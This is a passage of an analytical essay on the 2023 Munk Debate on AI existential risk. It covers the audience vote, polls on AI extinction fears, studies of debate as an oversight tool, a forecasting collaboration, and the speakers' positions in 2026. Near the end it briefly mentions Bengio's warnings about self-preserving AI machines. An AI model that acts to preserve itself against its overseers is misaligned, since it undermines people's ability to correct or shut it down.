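The opening majority shrank in seven of the nine debates, held steady in the one on populism, and grew in the one on political correctness. Seven of the nine had swings of at least six points, compared with about half of all 33 debates, so the pattern may be weaker in debates where the vote changed little.

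Equal persuasiveness can't believably explain the swing in most of these debates. It is hard to imagine 41% of each side changing their minds about refugees in one evening, and no amount of equal switching could have taken distrust of the media from 48% to 67%. The AI debate and the 2016 Trump debate are the only two where the swing could be explained by less than 10% of each side switching.

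## What the vote says about AI risk and about public opinion

### What a yes meant

Tegmark set the lowest threshold for a yes vote. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," he said, according to *Munk Debate on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2025. Even LeCun's estimate was above zero. In von Wendt's account, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping everyone out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

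Tegmark didn't need such a weak rule to call AI an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* lists his own estimate as above 10%, and most people would call a chance of extinction that high a threat.

The other speakers used different tests for an existential threat. According to Video Highlight, Bengio said that losing control of the future to machines would be existential even if humanity survived. Mitchell wanted scientific evidence of a threat in the foreseeable future. She had told Griffiths before the debate that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually and trusted engineers to make it safe.

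LeCun and Bengio disagreed partly about whether to count safety engineering when judging if AI is a threat. Bengio told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to a safety problem must think there is a problem. LeCun could have replied that bridges would fall without engineers, yet nobody calls bridge-building a threat. Both thought careless development could go badly wrong, but LeCun expected people to be careful without any special effort to make them so.

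Viewers on LessWrong complained that the speakers kept straying from the resolution. The speakers argued about how soon smarter machines would arrive, although an asteroid due in a hundred years would be an existential threat today. They also argued about whether governments should pause AI research and whether talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias. People can support or oppose a pause for reasons other than how large they think the risk is, but a listener who disliked the idea may have voted no for that reason alone.

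Even a listener who ignored all this had to decide what chance is large enough to count, so two people with the same estimate of the risk could vote differently. Suppose both think there is a 2% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. One reasons that nobody would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, and that 2% of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, so she votes for the resolution. The other votes against it because he remembers that "existential" was meant as a high bar and thinks a 2% chance is too small to meet it.

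We can therefore infer very little from the 64% yes vote at the close of the debate about how likely voters thought a catastrophe was. If people voted yes only when they put the chance at 50% or more, the average estimate was at least 32% (64% × 50%). If they voted yes at anything above 1%, the average could have been as low as about 0.64%.

*Munk Debate on AI* suggests a better resolution, "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity". That would have been easier to vote on, since people know what slowing down means. But it is about policy, so the result would not have shown how dangerous the voters thought AI was.

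### Whom the audience represented

People who buy tickets to a debate on AI do not represent the general public, as von Wendt noted. Pollsters have a similar problem with online panels that anyone can join. Roser (2026) left such polls out of his comparison in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

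The Canadian poll closest to the resolution is Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025). In that online survey, 50% of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity, 37% regarded it as an opportunity, and 13% were unsure. The changes it reports since September 2023, less than three months after the debate, imply that 46% saw a threat then, 40% saw an opportunity, and 14% were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, about 53% of Canadians saw a threat in September 2023, compared with 64% of the Toronto voters.

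The true gap may be wider or narrower than these 11 points. A "threat to humanity" could be much milder than extinction, so more people probably see AI as one than see it as an existential threat. But people who think AI is both a threat and an opportunity had to pick one, and some will have picked the opportunity, an option the Toronto ballot did not offer.

In the same Research Co. survey, Canadians' fear of AI was only loosely connected to the policies they supported. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who saw a threat rose by four points, but the share who wanted to slow AI development fell by six, to 49%. The share who wanted to abandon it altogether stayed at 13%.

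A more recent Canadian poll, the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026), was mainly about regulation and data centres. Three-quarters of Canadians doubted that any government could keep up with AI, and two-thirds would oppose a data centre where they live. Those answers suggest widespread distrust, but people can dislike a data centre for its noise or electricity use.

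American pollsters have asked about extinction more directly, and their results range from about a quarter of the public to about three-quarters. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes, much as Tegmark made it easy to agree with the motion in Toronto.

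*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a much lower figure. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that began in late May, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two surveys covered slightly different groups four months apart, but the wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned about it without thinking it likely.

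In April 2023, two months before the debate, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In early 2026, it asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

That second result is odd because AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025, so people had not stopped worrying about it. People probably find it easier to worry about a danger when the pollster names it.

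| Who answered | What they answered | Share agreeing or concerned |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, April 2023, YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Toronto audience, June 2023 | AI research and development poses an existential threat | 67% before, 64% after |
| Canadians, September 2023, Research Co. | AI is a threat to humanity, not an opportunity | 46% |
| US adults, early 2026, YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
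| US registered voters, May–June 2026, Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| US adults, September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Roser compared five American surveys about AI in general. In Pew's, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did so and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, without a middle answer, 34% said more good. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, so it is much clearer that opinion leans negative than how far it leans. The Toronto ballot had no middle answer either. Since 92% of the audience were open to changing their minds, many might have chosen "not sure" if the ballot had included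 it.

It is also unclear how seriously people mean these answers, though the Toronto audience at least cared enough to attend. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Some of them may feel that extinction is far away or that they can do nothing about it, but if they rank other issues higher, their belief is probably not firm.

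Someone worried about AI could also vote either way. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Bengio and Tegmark counted misuse by people as part of the threat. Mitchell argued in Toronto that people misuse all kinds of technology, and that this doesn't make AI research itself an existential threat.

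### Is the majority evidence?

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. If each of 1,000 voters has a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority is wrong more than 99% of the time.

Nobody knows whether lay voters are more likely than not to be right about machines that don't exist yet. The voters were also not independent, since they had read the same news and then heard the same four debaters. Condorcet's argument also needs a question with a right answer, but without an agreed outcome, probability or date, two people could vote differently and both be right.

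A better reason to give the vote some weight is that listeners can notice when a reply defeats an argument. They don't need a computer science degree to see, for instance, that LeCun's example of orangutans does little to answer Bengio. They are much less able to judge whether LeCun's unbuilt design for controllable AI would work, and his case depended heavily on it.

Researchers have used questions with known answers to test whether debates help non-experts judge which answer is right. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2022 with hard multiple-choice questions about written passages. People who read arguments for two competing answers did no better than people who read none. Adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

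Later experiments gave better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled debaters argue about a story that the judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, up from 60% without any help.

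People who come to a debate with strong opinions learn less from it. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides made people 4 to 10% more accurate than hearing a single AI system. People who began with mainstream beliefs improved most, while those who began sceptical improved by less than 5%.

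Listeners can sometimes pick out the truth, but the Toronto audience had a harder job than any of these judges. Khan's judges could see which quotations came from the story, while nobody in Roy Thomson Hall could check a speaker's claims about what GPT-4 had done. The judges who had never read the story also relied on the debate for their answer, whereas two-thirds of the Toronto voters supported the resolution before anyone spoke. Any evidence a debate gives about which arguments are sound should appear in the change between the votes, and the change in Toronto was too small and uncertain to show much.

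### Asking for probabilities instead

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took a very different approach to the same disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records. They spent about eight weeks reading, arguing and trying to find out why they disagreed. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

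The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, with numerical limits on population and economic output. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

A Munk ballot would have hidden nearly all of this. If everyone was close to their group's median and voted yes at any probability above 1%, both votes would have been 11 to 11. Under Tegmark's rule, both would have been 22 to 0. Neither result would show that the worried group had moved by five points, or that the two groups still differed by a factor of more than 150.

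The collaboration also showed how much the missing date in the Toronto resolution could matter. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. Some of these sceptics could sincerely have voted for the resolution.

Eight weeks of argument changed few minds, so the small net change after an hour and a half in Toronto is less surprising. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, while most of the Toronto audience said they were open to persuasion. With only 22 participants, the collaboration doesn't show what the public thinks either, but unlike the vote, it does show what each side believed.

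### The speakers in 2026

Tegmark has gone from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In October 2025, his Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He defended a ban against the policy analyst Dean Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, where they also discussed an "FDA for AI". He had made the same comparison in 2023, when he told The Hub that drug companies must persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it.

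Bengio signed the superintelligence statement too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that can answer questions and make predictions without having goals of its own. The aim is to avoid the self-preserving machines he warned about in Toronto. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He still considers large language models a dead end. About a year and a half remains of the five years he gave them, and the leading AI products are still based on them.

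Mitchell still works at the Santa Fe Institute. She continues to argue that high test scores can make AI systems seem to understand more than they do, and that researchers need more careful experiments to find out what the systems can do.
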